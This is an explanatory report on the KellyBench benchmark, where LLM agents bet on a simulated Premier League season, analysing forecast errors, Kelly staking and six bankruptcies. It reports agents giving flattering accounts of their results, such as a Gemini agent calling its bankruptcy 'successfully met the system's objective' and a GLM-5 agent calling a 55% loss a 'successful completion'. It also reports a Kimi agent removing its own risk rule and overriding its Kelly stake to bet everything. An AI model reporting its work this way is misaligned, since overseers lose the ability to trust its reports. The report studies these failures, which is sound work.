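| GPT-5.4 | +0.016 | −7.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.016 | −11.2% |
| GLM-5 | +0.054 | −51.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.068 | −66.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | +0.080 | −89.6% |

Every gap is positive, so all five models forecast worse than the odds they bet against. Models with larger gaps also lost more money. This suggests that poor forecasts drove the losses, but the sample is only five models, and the weaker forecasters also tended to make more staking mistakes.

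Even a small gap can cause large losses over many bets. A bettor with GPT-5.4's gap who made 115 full Kelly allocations at fair odds would typically lose a calculated 84% of the bankroll. GPT-5.4 lost much less, probably because it staked only a small part of its bankroll each time.

The gaps cover only the bets the agents chose to place, so they probably overstate how bad the forecasts were overall. An agent bets where its model's probabilities differ from the market's, and those are the matches where its model is most likely to be wrong. In one GPT-5.4 run, the agent measured its model's log loss at 0.974, close to the 0.971 for the market's closing odds. A forecaster who gave each of the three results a one-third chance would score 1.099.

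The bookmaker's margin reduces growth further. With a margin of 5.3%, the odds pay 1/(1.053*q*) instead of 1/*q*. A bettor who stakes the whole bankroll on each match loses ln 1.053, or about 0.052, of log growth per match, and would need a log loss 0.052 lower than the market's to break even. A sensible bettor holds most of the bankroll back, so the margin reduces their growth by less, roughly in proportion to the amount staked. Even so, an agent could forecast slightly better than the market and still lose money.

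### Where the false edges came from

Promoted teams were an obvious source of error in the estimated edge. Each season three clubs move up to the Premier League from the Championship, the division below. In 2023–24 they were Luton Town, Burnley and Sheffield United. Luton had not played in the top division since 1992, so the Premier League data, which start in 1993, contained none of its matches. Burnley's latest top-flight results were from 2021–22 and Sheffield United's from 2020–21. The agents had Championship data, but promoted clubs usually change their squads, and teams from the two divisions rarely meet except in cup matches. At least one of the three promoted clubs played in 108 of the season's 380 matches.

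Grady and colleagues found that 22 of the 25 runs had no general method for promoted teams. They also say that no model had a general solution, which leaves the other three runs unexplained. One GLM-5 run noticed on the first matchday that Luton had no history and that the apparent edge on their matches was an artefact of the model. It wrote a rule to skip Luton's matches but kept betting freely on Burnley and Sheffield United. One GPT-5.4 run used the bookmaker's odds to set its forecasts for teams it didn't recognize, which prevented it from finding false edges on those teams, but also real ones.

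In one run, Kimi K2.5 did the opposite. It trained a model on statistics accumulated from 1993 to 2023 and never updated it. The model estimated an edge of 233% on Sheffield United, which was bottom of the league, because it relied on the club's win rate across all those years. At odds of 10.0, for example, an edge that large implies a 33% chance of winning, and the Kelly stake would be 26% of the bankroll.

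In several runs, Opus recognized that its model was wrong about promoted teams but followed the model anyway. In one case, it reasoned that the edge on Burnley was implausible given the squad, but that it should stick to its model-based approach. KellyBench's instructions, which included a threat to ban agents that bet on intuition, may have encouraged this. The agent could have obeyed the instructions and still written a rule to reject implausibly large edges.

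Agents also systematically misjudged draws and longshots in 22 of the 25 runs. GLM-5's best run assumed that every match had a 25% chance of ending in a draw. That is close to the historical average of 97 draws in 380 matches, but the 2023–24 season had only 82, or 21.6%. The assumption also ignores differences between matches. A draw is less likely when one team is much stronger, so bookmakers offer higher odds on it. With a fixed 25% chance, the estimated edge is therefore largest where draws are least likely. At the odds of 5.5 available on a draw between Burnley and City, it is 37.5%.

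Long odds also magnify ordinary errors in the estimated probability. An error of three percentage points changes the estimated edge by 4 points at odds of 1.33 and by 30 points at odds of 10.0. An agent that ranks bets by edge will therefore tend to pick longshots, even if its probabilities for them are at least as accurate as those for other bets.

Some models used the bookmakers' odds as inputs, which also created false edges. One Gemini 3.1 Pro run trained a model on five columns of odds and nothing else. Such a model can improve on the odds only by finding a consistent bias in them. Grady and colleagues concluded that its predictions added noise, and the run lost 63.6%.

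Agents might have caught these problems with a good backtest, which simulates a betting strategy on past matches. But in 7 of the 25 runs, the results being predicted had leaked into the backtest or the prediction process. The most extreme case was Opus's most profitable run, whose backtest showed a return of 9,858%. The agent had adjusted the model's probabilities to fit the results in all its training data, then tested the model on matches from the same data.

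That run still made 21.5% in the real simulation. Grady and colleagues credit its conservative stakes, which were a quarter of the Kelly amount and never more than 8% of the bankroll. Small stakes can explain why the run avoided a large loss, but the profit must have come from a real edge or from luck, and the backtest could not show which.

### Why the largest apparent edges are often errors

Even a model with no systematic bias will produce false edges if the bettor picks the bets that look best. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed. An option can have the highest estimate because it is good or because the error in its estimate is large and positive, so the highest estimate tends to be too high.

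Their simplest example, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is correct on average, with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates still overstates the true value by 0.85 on average.

A KellyBench agent chooses from more options, with up to 15 possible bets on an average matchday. Suppose that every bet has a true edge of −5%, and that the agent's estimates of the edges are right on average but have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. About five of the 15 bets will appear profitable, and the best will appear to have an edge of 12%, but all of them will lose an average of 5p per pound staked. If the agent demands an apparent edge of at least 10%, it will place only about one bet per matchday, with the same expected loss per pound but a higher apparent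 edge. Kelly staking then puts the most money on the bets whose edges the agent has overestimated most.

Selection can also mislead an agent when it chooses a strategy. If it tests many rules on the same past seasons, the best result will be partly luck. One GLM-5 run found a strategy that returned 2.62% in backtesting and used it without checking it on held-out data. Grady and colleagues also describe a procedure that chose a model's input variables by their performance on one set of matches. None of the variables it added helped on later matches.

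The human bettor with the best result in the comparison was much stricter. This person, who had two years' experience of football modelling and a week to work on the problem, designed about 260 variables and kept fewer than 10. Several of the rejected variables had worked well for a few seasons and then failed in the final test. The resulting strategy placed only 39 bets all season.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as a statistics blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out. This method treats each estimate as one of a group and moves it towards a common value, with the noisiest estimates moving furthest. For a bettor, the market's probability is an obvious value to move towards.

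### Blending the model with the market

Bill Benter, who built a computer system for betting on horse races in Hong Kong, did something similar. His method has two steps. The first is to build a model from information about the horses, ignoring the odds. The second is to combine the model's probability, *m*, with the market's, *q*, using weights fitted to a separate set of races:

blended probability ∝ *q*^α × *m*^γ.

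The sign ∝ means the results are then rescaled to add up to 100%. If the model has no information that the market lacks, the fitted γ should be close to zero. The blend then reproduces the market's probabilities, and the bettor finds nothing to bet on.

The estimated edge and the stake depend heavily on the weights given to the market and the model. With equal weights, Burnley's calculated chance of beating City is 23.7%, which still implies an edge of 90%. With 0.9 on the market and 0.1 on the model, the chance is 13.7%, the edge falls to 10%, and the full Kelly stake falls to 1.4% of the bankroll, or about £3. An agent therefore has to estimate the weights from matches it did not use to fit its model.

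Sung and Johnson (2007), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of One- and Two-Step Conditional Logit Models*, compared Benter's two-step method with a one-step model that used the odds as one input among many, as some KellyBench agents did. They fitted both models to 1,110 races at Wolverhampton, an English racecourse, and used them to make Kelly bets on the next 565. Both models made a profit, but the two-step model made substantially more. One possible reason, which Benter had raised, is that the odds already reflect most of the other inputs, so a one-step model can have trouble separating their effects.

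Evidence from one racecourse in the 1990s may not carry over to the Premier League, whose betting market is among the hardest to beat. Grady and colleagues still see blending as a way for agents to use information they don't have, such as late team news, because the odds already reflect it. One Opus run adopted a blend during the season.

Fractional Kelly is itself a simple way to blend the estimate *p* with the market's implied probability, as Morse shows in *Fractional Kelly*. If *q* is now the raw implied probability, the Kelly stake is (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*). Replacing *p* with the weighted average *kp* + (1 − *k*)*q* multiplies the stake by *k*. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) reaches the same result and offers it as a justification for fractional Kelly, which many bettors use without justifying it.

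A quarter Kelly bettor behaves like a full Kelly bettor who gives the model's probability a weight of 25% and the probability implied by the odds 75%. On the opening day, this meant betting as if Burnley had a 19.4% chance, below the model's 40.1% but still far above the market's estimate.

The two methods differ when the apparent edge is small. Fractional Kelly reduces every stake but never cancels a bet, because it averages the model's probability with the break-even probability, which includes the bookmaker's margin. Averaging with the market's rescaled probability, which excludes the margin, can cancel a bet. The model's probability for under 2.5 goals was 49.5%, the market's rescaled probability was 43.2%, and the break-even probability was 45.5%. With a 25% weight on the model, the average is 44.7%, which is below break-even, so the agent would not have placed its £5 bet.

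### Shrinking the stake

In *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty* (2013), Rose Baker and Ian McHale adjusted for estimation error by shrinking the Kelly stake. They assumed that the bettor's estimates scatter around the true probability. The bettor multiplies the Kelly stake from each estimate by a factor *k*, chosen to give the highest average growth across all possible estimates. The best *k* is less than one because overestimates do more harm than underestimates. The proof assumes that the bettor can take either side of the bet, which KellyBench doesn't allow. In simulations and on tennis betting data, the smaller stakes did better than ordinary Kelly stakes.

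Morse reproduced their calculation for a 70% chance at even money. When the estimates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best stake is nearly full Kelly. At 20 points, it is about half. The post *Never Go Full Kelly* gives a rule of thumb that fits both results:

*k* = *e*² / (*e*² + *σ*²),

where *e* is the true edge and *σ* is the standard deviation of the estimated edge. The rule suggests that quarter Kelly is often too bold for football. With a true edge of 3% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the best *k* is about 8%, or roughly a twelfth of the Kelly stake. In practice, the bettor doesn't know the true edge and has to estimate that too.

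A commenter on *Never Go Full Kelly* objected that uncertainty alone is no reason to bet less. For any fixed stake, expected log growth is linear in the probability of winning, so only the average of the possible probabilities matters. By this argument, bettors who have already accounted for all the evidence, including the odds, should stake the full Kelly amount implied by their best estimate. The post's author replied that the argument for betting less concerns a different case, where the stake depends on an estimate that may be too high or too low.

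The two positions are consistent because the commenter is describing a final, considered belief, while Baker and McHale's method applies to a raw estimate. The 40.1% for Burnley came directly from a model, and the agent staked money on it without adjusting it for the odds or the model's likely error.

Other researchers have also found reasons to stake less. In *Modified Kelly Criterion*, Chu, Wu and Swartz note that sports bettors often overestimate their chance of winning, and their adjusted stakes are smaller than Kelly's in every case they study. In *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, Metel (2017) compares several ways of allowing for errors in the estimated probabilities when an event has many possible outcomes. Robust optimization, which looks for stakes that perform well even if the probabilities are somewhat wrong, gave the highest returns while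 betting much less than standard Kelly staking.

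## The stakes agents planned and the stakes they placed

Many KellyBench agents described the Kelly criterion correctly but then placed stakes that didn't follow it. Grady and colleagues call this disconnect between reasoning and execution the most pervasive failure in the benchmark.

### From a rule to a stake

To bet according to a staking rule, an agent has to describe the rule, write code for it, and run that code before each bet with current inputs, such as the live bankroll and a realistic probability. The agent also has to enter the resulting stake itself, because the tool that places bets is separate from the one that runs programs.

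Nearly every model described the rule. In one run, Kimi K2.5 also wrote a correct function that returned a quarter of the Kelly stake, or zero if there was no edge, but it never used the function in its betting. Gemini 3.1 Pro did use its staking code in its profitable run, but gave it a fixed bankroll of £200 instead of the real one. Kimi's formulas were correct in other runs too, but the probabilities it put into them were often badly wrong, as when they produced a 233% edge on Sheffield United.

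In 9 of the 25 runs, the agent placed its bets without using the Kelly criterion or any other principled way of sizing stakes. In 7 runs, it wrote Kelly code but never used it when placing bets. A run can appear in both counts, so between 9 and 16 runs had at least one of these problems.

The count of nine depends on what qualifies as principled. GPT-5.4 staked a flat percentage in its runs, and Grady and colleagues praise it elsewhere for using systematic rules. If the nine included all five of its runs, only four would be left for Gemini, GLM-5 and Kimi, which seem to have used flat or improvised stakes in more than four runs. The nine therefore probably exclude at least some of GPT-5.4's runs.

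### What each model staked

The table shows the rules that agents followed when they placed bets, which often differed from the ones they had discussed.

| Model | Usual stake | Exceptions and details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Flat 4% to 8% of the bankroll | One run switched to penny bets |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.15 to 0.25 of the Kelly stake | A minimum of £2 to £5 set many stakes; the best run also had a maximum of 8% of the bankroll |
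| GLM-5 | Flat 5%, quarter Kelly or full Kelly | The rule varied between runs |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Flat amounts, or 0.05 to 0.10 of the Kelly stake | One run staked £10 on every bet |
| Kimi K2.5 | Improvised flat amounts | Agents rarely used their Kelly code, though one run did stake quarter Kelly |

Opus followed its plan more closely than the other agents, but its £5 minimum stake removed much of the caution of fractional Kelly. For a bet at odds of 2.0 with a true edge of 3%, the Kelly stake is 3% of the bankroll, so quarter Kelly on £220 is £1.65. The minimum raises this to £5, which is 2.3% of the bankroll and about three quarters of the Kelly stake. If the bankroll falls to £122, where Opus's worst run finished, £5 is 4.1% of the bankroll, more than the full Kelly stake.

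The distortion is larger at long odds. With the same 3% edge at odds of 5.0, the Kelly stake is only 0.75% of the bankroll. A £5 bet from £220 is three times that, enough to make expected growth negative. A minimum stake also inflates the bets with the smallest apparent edges the most, and a modest error in the probability can mean that those bets have no edge at all. An agent could have avoided the problem by skipping any bet whose calculated stake was below the minimum.

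### GPT-5.4's most profitable run

In GPT-5.4's best run, which returned 34.1%, the agent used two standard prediction methods, a random forest and a logistic regression, and staked a flat 8% of its bankroll on each bet. The bankroll peaked at £496. The agent then lost ten bets in a row in March and April, which at 8% a bet would leave 43% of the bankroll.

The £8.64 bet on Arsenal against Aston Villa, at odds of 10.0, rescued the run. The following calculation assumes that the stake was 8% of the bankroll, that it was the only bet that day, and that all later stakes were also percentages of the bankroll:

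1. The win raised the bankroll from £108 to £185.76. A loss would have reduced it to £99.36.
2. The run finished with £295, so later bets multiplied the bankroll by 295 / 185.76, or 1.59.
3. The same later results after a loss would have turned £99.36 into about £158, a return of −28%.

The market odds implied a roughly 9.5% chance of winning this bet. The win added 0.54 to the run's log growth, but the total for the season was 0.29, so the other bets together shrank the bankroll.

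The models' ranking also depended on this bet. If it had lost, GPT-5.4's mean return over five runs would have been about −20% instead of −7.9%, well below Opus's −11.2%.

Betting results often depend on a few large wins. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) reports a simulation of betting on 280 matches while they were being played. Kelly staking returned 1.0%, but removing the two most profitable matches turned that into a loss. Setting stakes so that every winning bet paid back the same amount returned 1.4%, and six matches had to be removed to produce a loss. That method stakes less at longer odds, so if it staked 8% of the bankroll at odds of 2.0, it would stake 1.6% at 10.0. GPT-5.4's flat rule staked 8% at both odds, so its results depended much more on whether a few longshots won.

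### Gemini 3.1 Pro's fixed £200

Gemini's profitable run returned 33.7% and had a different flaw. Its agent retrained its models every day and used what Grady and colleagues call 5% fractional Kelly sizing. This could mean a twentieth of the Kelly stake or a limit of 5% of the bankroll. Either way, the agent's code calculated stakes from a hard-coded bankroll of £200, so no stake could exceed £10. The calculated figures in the table compare a £10 stake with bankrolls of different sizes.

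| Real bankroll | £10 as a share of it | Stake at a true 5% |
|---|---|---|
| £400 | 2.5% | £20 |
| £294 (the run's final bankroll) | 3.4% | £14.70 |
| £200 | 5% | £10 |
| £100 | 10% | £5 |
| £50 | 20% | £2.50 |

The error made the agent stake a smaller share of its bankroll as it won, and would have made it stake a larger share as it lost. From £50, five losing £10 bets in a row would end the run, while five losing bets at 5% of the current bankroll would leave about £39.

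Gemini's code set stakes as if the money came from outside the bankroll, like the dollar Kelly's gambler is given to bet each week, but every loss reduced the bankroll. The agent could see its real bankroll after every matchday.

Grady and colleagues call this a critical flaw because it prevented the winnings from compounding. It probably cost the agent little in this run. The agent made a profit of about £74, or 37% of £200. If it had placed the same bets as shares of its live bankroll, its return could not have exceeded about 45%, which is what that 37% would compound to with no losses along the way. Losing bets would have lowered the return, possibly below the 33.7% the agent achieved.

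In a different Gemini run, the agent wrote Kelly code but never ran it. Instead it staked £10 on every bet, which is dangerous when the bankroll is falling, and it went bankrupt.

### Did the agents know what to do?

Grady and colleagues see these cases as examples of a broader gap between what agents know and what they do. Agents described promising strategies without checking that their code implemented them, or diagnosed problems without fixing them.

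In its best run, GLM-5 wrote three documents criticizing its own strategy, and correctly identified its fixed 25% chance of a draw and its overestimate of home advantage as faults. When its bankroll was down to about £97, it noted that home teams it had given a 40% chance of winning were winning only about 30% of the time. It never corrected the model, but it started to require larger apparent edges before betting, and its bankroll recovered from a low of £93 to finish at about £189. The diagnosis may therefore have influenced which bets it placed, even though the forecasts stayed the same.

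Other researchers call this the knowing–doing gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a test of Gemma2 27B, a much smaller model than those in KellyBench. The researchers asked it to choose repeatedly among several options with unknown rewards, using a standard rule that favours options that have high average rewards or that the model has rarely tried. The model's calculations were approximately right, but it often did not choose the option they favoured.

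KellyBench provides weaker evidence of such a gap, because an agent needs a good probability as well as the correct Kelly formula to know the right stake. If Kimi had applied its quarter Kelly function to an estimated 233% edge at odds of 10.0, it would have staked about 6.5% of the bankroll on a bet that probably had no edge. Some agents followed their Kelly rules and still did badly. GLM-5's bankrupt run used quarter Kelly, as did a Kimi run that lost 77.7%. GPT-5.4, which did not use Kelly stakes, had the smallest average loss.

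Grady and colleagues don't make the comparison needed to measure how much the gap cost the agents. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks where conditions such as customer demand change without warning, compares each agent with a reference strategy that has the same information. If the reference strategy had better information, its lead would combine losses from what the agent didn't know with losses from what it knew but didn't act on.

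For KellyBench, researchers could replay the season using the probabilities an agent's model produced during a run and the staking rule the agent had described. The difference between the two final bankrolls would be the cost of not following the rule. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) uses a similar method to study an agent that trades on prediction markets. It reuses stored forecasts and changes only how the agent trades on them, so the forecasts cannot explain any difference in the results.

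### Flat stakes as a reasonable choice

An agent that discusses the Kelly criterion and then stakes a flat percentage may have a good reason. A flat stake, unlike a Kelly stake, doesn't grow when the agent overestimates its edge. Matter of Stats' *What's the Difference Between Level Staking and Kelly Staking?* reports that gambling advisers who recommend flat stakes believe nobody can tell when the edge on a particular bet is larger than usual.

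*When Is Kelly-Staking Superior to Level-Staking?*, from the same sports statistics blog, Matter of Stats, tested the idea by simulating 1,000 combinations of assumptions about the bookmaker's and the bettor's errors, with 100 seasons of 185 games for each. Kelly staking did better than flat stakes in about 41% of the combinations. That figure fell to 11% when the standard deviation of the bettor's probabilities was above 9 percentage points and the bookmaker overrated home teams by more than 0.4 points. It rose to 68% when both were below those levels. The bookmaker's bias mattered about twice as much as the bettor's precision.

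In *An Investigation of Sports Betting Selection and Sizing* (2023), Beggy, Kim and colleagues compared staking rules on past matches from the top five European football leagues. They treated the average odds across bookmakers as a guide to the true probabilities and bet whenever one bookmaker offered much better odds than the average. The Kelly bettors started with $10,000.

| Minimum apparent edge | Number of bets | Flat $50 | Quarter Kelly | Half Kelly | Full Kelly |
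|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 79,860 | Ruin | Ruin | Ruin | Ruin |
| 5% | 10,275 | +$10,000 | +$40,374 | Ruin | Ruin |
| 10% | 369 | +$2,934 | +$62,425 | +$115,097 | −$1,549 |

With a 5% minimum edge, the flat bettor made a profit while the full and half Kelly bettors lost everything. Full Kelly once put 90% of the bankroll on a single bet, which lost. Quarter Kelly, however, did better than flat stakes. No rule survived the weakest selection of bets. The students chose their preferred settings using the same matches they used to measure profits, so the profits are probably overstated.

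In *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice*, Uhrín, Šourek and colleagues (2021) tested staking rules more strictly, tuning each rule on one set of matches and evaluating it on another. Their football data covered 32,000 matches, and their prediction model was slightly worse than the bookmaker. Its log loss was about 0.013 higher, close to the 0.016 gap that GPT-5.4 and Opus had on their chosen bets. Full Kelly led to ruin in all 1,000 simulated sequences of matches, while fractional Kelly avoided ruin in every one and typically multiplied the bankroll by ten. Conditions were easier than in KellyBench, with a bookmaker margin of 3% and opening odds, which are usually less accurate than closing odds.

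They also found that informal staking rules did worse than formal ones. On horse races, where their model was better than the market, staking a tuned fixed fraction on the outcome with the highest expected value led to ruin in 36% of simulations, compared with 0.6% for full Kelly. This rule resembles GPT-5.4's, but it is a harsh test of flat staking because it always picks the bet that looks best, which in horse racing can be an extreme longshot.

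Together, these studies suggest that a flat rule is safer than full Kelly when the probabilities are unreliable, but that a well-chosen fraction of Kelly is better still. GPT-5.4's choice of a flat rule was therefore defensible, but the size of its stakes was much harder to justify. The $50 bets in the student study were 0.5% of $10,000, while GPT-5.4 staked 4% to 8%. A bettor who knew no more than the market and placed 115 bets, GPT-5.4's average, would expect to lose about 21% of the bankroll with 4% stakes and 37% with 8% stakes.

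Grady and colleagues don't report why GPT-5.4 switched to a simpler rule, so the choice could have been deliberate or merely convenient. Their scoring system makes little allowance for a deliberate choice. They graded each run's strategy on a 52-point scale that they developed with experts from betting funds. The scale gives two points for fractional Kelly, one for full Kelly and none for anything else. A small flat stake therefore scores lower than full Kelly, even though full Kelly is much more dangerous for a bettor with weak forecasts.

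### Tool-call errors

Some agents may have failed to follow their staking rules because they had trouble operating the software. In 13 of the 25 runs, the agent failed to use the betting tools correctly. Grady and colleagues don't say how many of these errors changed a stake, but they describe Kimi's failures as mainly technical.

Kimi never used its quarter Kelly staking function, and Grady and colleagues blame this on malformed commands. Kimi began to send these as the run grew longer, including about 50 in a row that contained only a few punctuation marks. It noticed that nothing was coming back but kept sending the same command. One malformed command also placed 98% of the bankroll on a single match. Neither the unused function nor the 98% bet shows what Kimi would have staked if its commands had worked, so they are weak evidence of how it judged risk. They do show that it could not recognize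 a technical fault and stop betting until it had fixed it.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model can avoid the knowing–doing gap by having an external program run the algorithm it has written. KellyBench agents could do this, but they had to remember to run the program and then enter the result. In *Beyond Forecasting*, a separate part of the prediction-market agent's software sets every stake automatically, at a quarter of the Kelly amount because the probability is only an estimate.

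Technical trouble and sensible doubt about the probabilities explain only some of the departures from the rules. In Gemini's £10 run, which ended in bankruptcy, the agent could place bets, but its fixed stake became a larger share of the bankroll as the money ran out. In another Kimi run, the agent calculated a Kelly stake for its final bet, then overrode it and staked everything it had left.

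## Ruin and how six runs reached it

Grady and colleagues count a run as ruined if it finishes with a bankroll of £0, and they say a model experienced ruin if any of its five runs ended this way. A Kimi K2.5 run that finished with £25 therefore avoided ruin, although it lost 89% of its money.

Ruin ends the betting permanently, because an agent with no money cannot place a bet and the simulation does not move to the next matchday until the agent has placed one. An agent with even £25 left can still bet and may recover. GLM-5's best run doubled its money from a low of £93.

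The £25 run's losses are also hard to trace. The bankroll peaked at £374, and the agent won 62.3% of its bets, the highest share of any run. It stopped using its model in mid-December and then had trouble sending commands. Grady and colleagues say that compulsory minimum bets drained the rest of the bankroll. Penny bets cannot explain that loss, because losing one on every matchday of the season would cost only £1.20. Either the agent's compulsory bets were much larger than they had to be, or most of the money had gone before they began.

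### How a bankroll can reach zero

In theory, a bettor who always stakes the same share, less than 100%, of the current bankroll never reaches zero, because every loss leaves some of the money. A bettor who started with £220, placed one bet of 8% of the current bankroll on each of 120 matchdays and lost them all would still have about a penny.

Thorp assumes that money can be divided without limit, so he counts such a bettor as ruined if a negative growth rate shrinks the bankroll towards zero. Grady and colleagues count an agent as ruined only if its bankroll reaches exactly zero, so it has to get there some other way.

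The simplest way to reach ruin is to stake everything on one bet. Even if every bet has a 75% chance of winning, a bettor who stakes everything each time has a calculated 94% chance of ruin within ten bets.

Fixed stakes in pounds can also ruin a bettor, but more slowly. As the bankroll falls, each stake takes a larger share of it. The table gives calculated figures for a bettor who stakes £10 at a time at odds of 2.0 and has a true 55% chance of winning each bet.

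| Current bankroll | £10 as a share of it | Chance of ever losing everything |
|---|---|---|
| £220 | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| £100 | 10% | 13% |
| £50 | 20% | 37% |
| £20 | 50% | 67% |

This bettor has a 10% edge on every bet. Without an edge, a bettor who keeps staking £10 is certain to go broke eventually. Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs averaged 360 bets. Over that many £10 bets at close to even money, a bettor who knows no more than the market has a roughly 56% chance of losing all £220.

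Several bets on the same matchday can also add up to the whole bankroll and all lose, even if each stake looks modest.

The last way to go bankrupt is through minimum stakes and rounding. A bettor whose code never stakes less than £5 stakes everything when the bankroll falls to £5. Thorp notes that any minimum bet makes ruin possible, but that the chance is negligible for a bettor with an edge if the minimum is small compared with the starting money. KellyBench's compulsory bet could be as small as a penny, or 1/22,000 of the starting bankroll, so an agent with more than £1.20 could reach the end of the season whatever the results. Every bankruptcy therefore came from stakes far larger than the rules required, whether the agent chose them or placed them by mistake.

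### Kimi K2.5's two bankruptcies

Early in the season, the agent in one Kimi run removed a rule that had kept it from backing unlikely outcomes, and began to place bets that it gave less than a 30% chance of winning. For its final bet, it calculated a Kelly stake but ignored it and staked everything it had left.

The Kelly formula never recommends staking the whole bankroll unless the bettor is certain to win, because the Kelly stake, as a fraction of the bankroll, can't exceed the probability of winning. If the agent gave its last bet a 30% chance, for example, the Kelly stake was below 30% of the bankroll at any odds. Grady and colleagues don't report how much money was at risk, so the agent may have lost a healthy bankroll or the last few pounds of one that was nearly gone.

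This is the only one of the six bankruptcies in which the published account fully explains how the bankroll reached zero.

In the other Kimi run, a malformed command staked £251 on Burnley against Luton Town, 98% of a bankroll of about £256. The agent was 16% ahead at the time. It had built a prediction model with 18 input variables but never ran the script that produced the predictions, so the profit did not come from the model.

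The lost bet should have left about £5. The bankroll would have had to grow fifty-fold to recover, but £5 is enough for 500 one-penny bets, so the agent could easily have finished the season. Grady and colleagues say the run ended with this bet and list it as bankrupt, but they don't explain what happened to the last £5. Kimi's published average return of −89.6% supports a final bankroll of zero, since the average would have been about −89.2% if this run had kept £5. The agent probably lost the remainder on further bets, perhaps through more malformed commands.

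### Gemini 3.1 Pro's three bankruptcies

One Gemini agent staked £10 on every bet, using a model with nine input variables that it never retrained. Fixed stakes can reduce a bankroll to a few pounds, but rarely to exactly zero. The betting tool rejects any stake larger than the bankroll, so an agent with £7 left cannot bet £10, and wins at odds such as 1.67 make it unlikely that the bankroll will ever be an exact multiple of £10. The agent probably reduced its last stake to whatever it had left, although keeping a penny would have been enough to continue. Grady and colleagues don't describe this final bet.

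Another Gemini agent combined a standard statistical model with Elo ratings, which score teams by their past results. It did not require a minimum edge before betting. On the second matchday it placed 13 bets at once, staking a total of 38% of its bankroll. Only nine matches remained in the opening round of fixtures, so it must have placed more than one bet on some of them.

Grady and colleagues say that this began a decline that the run could not recover from. The bets were reckless, but they could not have caused ruin on their own. If all 13 had lost, the agent would have kept 62% of its money, or about £136 if it still had £220 before them. Even losing the same share on ten matchdays in a row would have left almost £2. The agent must have staked a much larger share of its bankroll later, but the published account doesn't include those bets.

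The remaining Gemini agent deliberately lowered its minimum edge to −10%, so it accepted bets on which its own model predicted a loss of up to 10p per pound staked. At KellyBench's typical margin, a model that agreed exactly with the market would give every bet an edge of about −5%, and the new limit would have allowed all of them.

The Kelly stake on a bet with a negative edge is zero, so the agent must have used some other rule to size these bets. Grady and colleagues don't give a reason for the lowered limit, but the agent may have lowered it because it had to bet every matchday and no bet was worth backing by its model's estimates. If so, a penny bet would have met the requirement at almost no cost.

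Negative edges alone don't explain a bankroll of zero. By calculation, a bettor who stakes 5% of the current bankroll on each of 360 bets, at a true edge of −10%, would still finish with 16% of the starting money on average. Grady and colleagues don't say which stakes ended the run.

Near-misses also occurred in runs that survived. Early in the season, the agent in the Gemini run that lost 63.6% bet £100, about 45% of the starting bankroll, and won. The number of ruined runs therefore understates how often agents took risks that could have cost them much of their bankroll.

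### GLM-5's bankruptcy on quarter Kelly

GLM-5's ruined run lasted until matchday 76. It is the hardest to explain because the agent used quarter Kelly stakes, which should make ruin almost impossible. A full Kelly stake, as a fraction of the bankroll, can't exceed the probability of winning, so a quarter Kelly stake is always less than 25% of the bankroll.

Simultaneous bets are an unlikely explanation. Quarter Kelly stakes on the three results of a match always total less than 25% of the bankroll, and a bet on the number of goals adds less than another 25%. The agent would have needed to bet on at least three matches at once, using a model whose predictions were almost certain for all of them.

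Bad forecasts alone also don't seem to be enough to cause ruin. On the opening day, a Claude Opus 4.6 agent placed a quarter Kelly bet on Burnley that had an expected log growth of about −0.02 if the market's estimate was right. GLM-5 averaged 221 bets per run, which implies about 140 by matchday 76. If every one had been as bad as the Burnley bet, the bankroll would typically have fallen to about £12. With a constant stake of 10% of the bankroll, it would take 95 losses in a row to bring £220 below a penny.

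The agent must therefore have departed from quarter Kelly at some point, or something must have gone wrong when it placed its bets. A minimum stake in pounds would explain the result, but Grady and colleagues report one only for Opus. They also report a "context-window collapse" in one GLM-5 run, which presumably means its text outgrew what the model could handle at once, but they don't say whether this was the bankrupt run.

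Without the record of its last bets, this run is poor evidence against fractional Kelly.

### How the agents described their losses

After losing everything, the Gemini agent with the £10 stakes wrote that it had "successfully met the system's objective". Its objective was to maximise long-term bankroll growth, and ruin is the worst possible result by that measure. The agent may have been thinking of the instruction to follow a consistent set of rules, which it arguably did obey.

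A GLM-5 agent that did not go bankrupt gave a similar verdict, calling a 55% fall in its bankroll a "successful completion". Its run finished 62.1% down.

After going bankrupt, the Gemini agent that had accepted negative edges alternated between checking the fixtures and checking its bankroll for about 3,500 lines of output. The rules partly explain this loop, because the agent had to place a bet to move on and had no money for one. It could have reported that it was bankrupt and stopped.

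Grady and colleagues don't report what the agents in the other four bankrupt runs wrote about their losses. The statements they do report came after the money was gone, so they reveal little about how the agents weighed the risk beforehand. But they suggest that a person supervising such an agent should check the account balance rather than rely on the agent's summary.

### Returns for all 25 runs

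The table lists each model's returns from best to worst. Grady and colleagues report most of them. An asterisk marks values inferred from a model's average, and a dagger marks returns calculated from a final bankroll in pounds. Mean log growth is also calculated.

| Model | Returns of the five runs | Mean return | Mean log growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +34.1%, three runs averaging −13.6%*, −32.9% | −7.9% | −0.11 at best |
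| Claude Opus 4.6 | +21.5%, −0.3%, −13.8%, −19%*, −44.7% | −11.2% | −0.15 |
| GLM-5 | −14.3%, −29.7%, −52%*, −62.1%, −100% | −51.6% | minus infinity |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +33.7%, −63.6%, −100%, −100%, −100% | −66.0% | minus infinity |
| Kimi K2.5 | −77.7%, −82%†, −89%†, −100%, −100% | −89.6% | minus infinity |

GPT-5.4's mean log growth would be −0.11 if the three unreported returns were equal, and lower if they differed.

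The paper's main text confirms that both GPT-5.4 and Opus avoided ruin in every run, so the appendix passage that credits only Opus is wrong.

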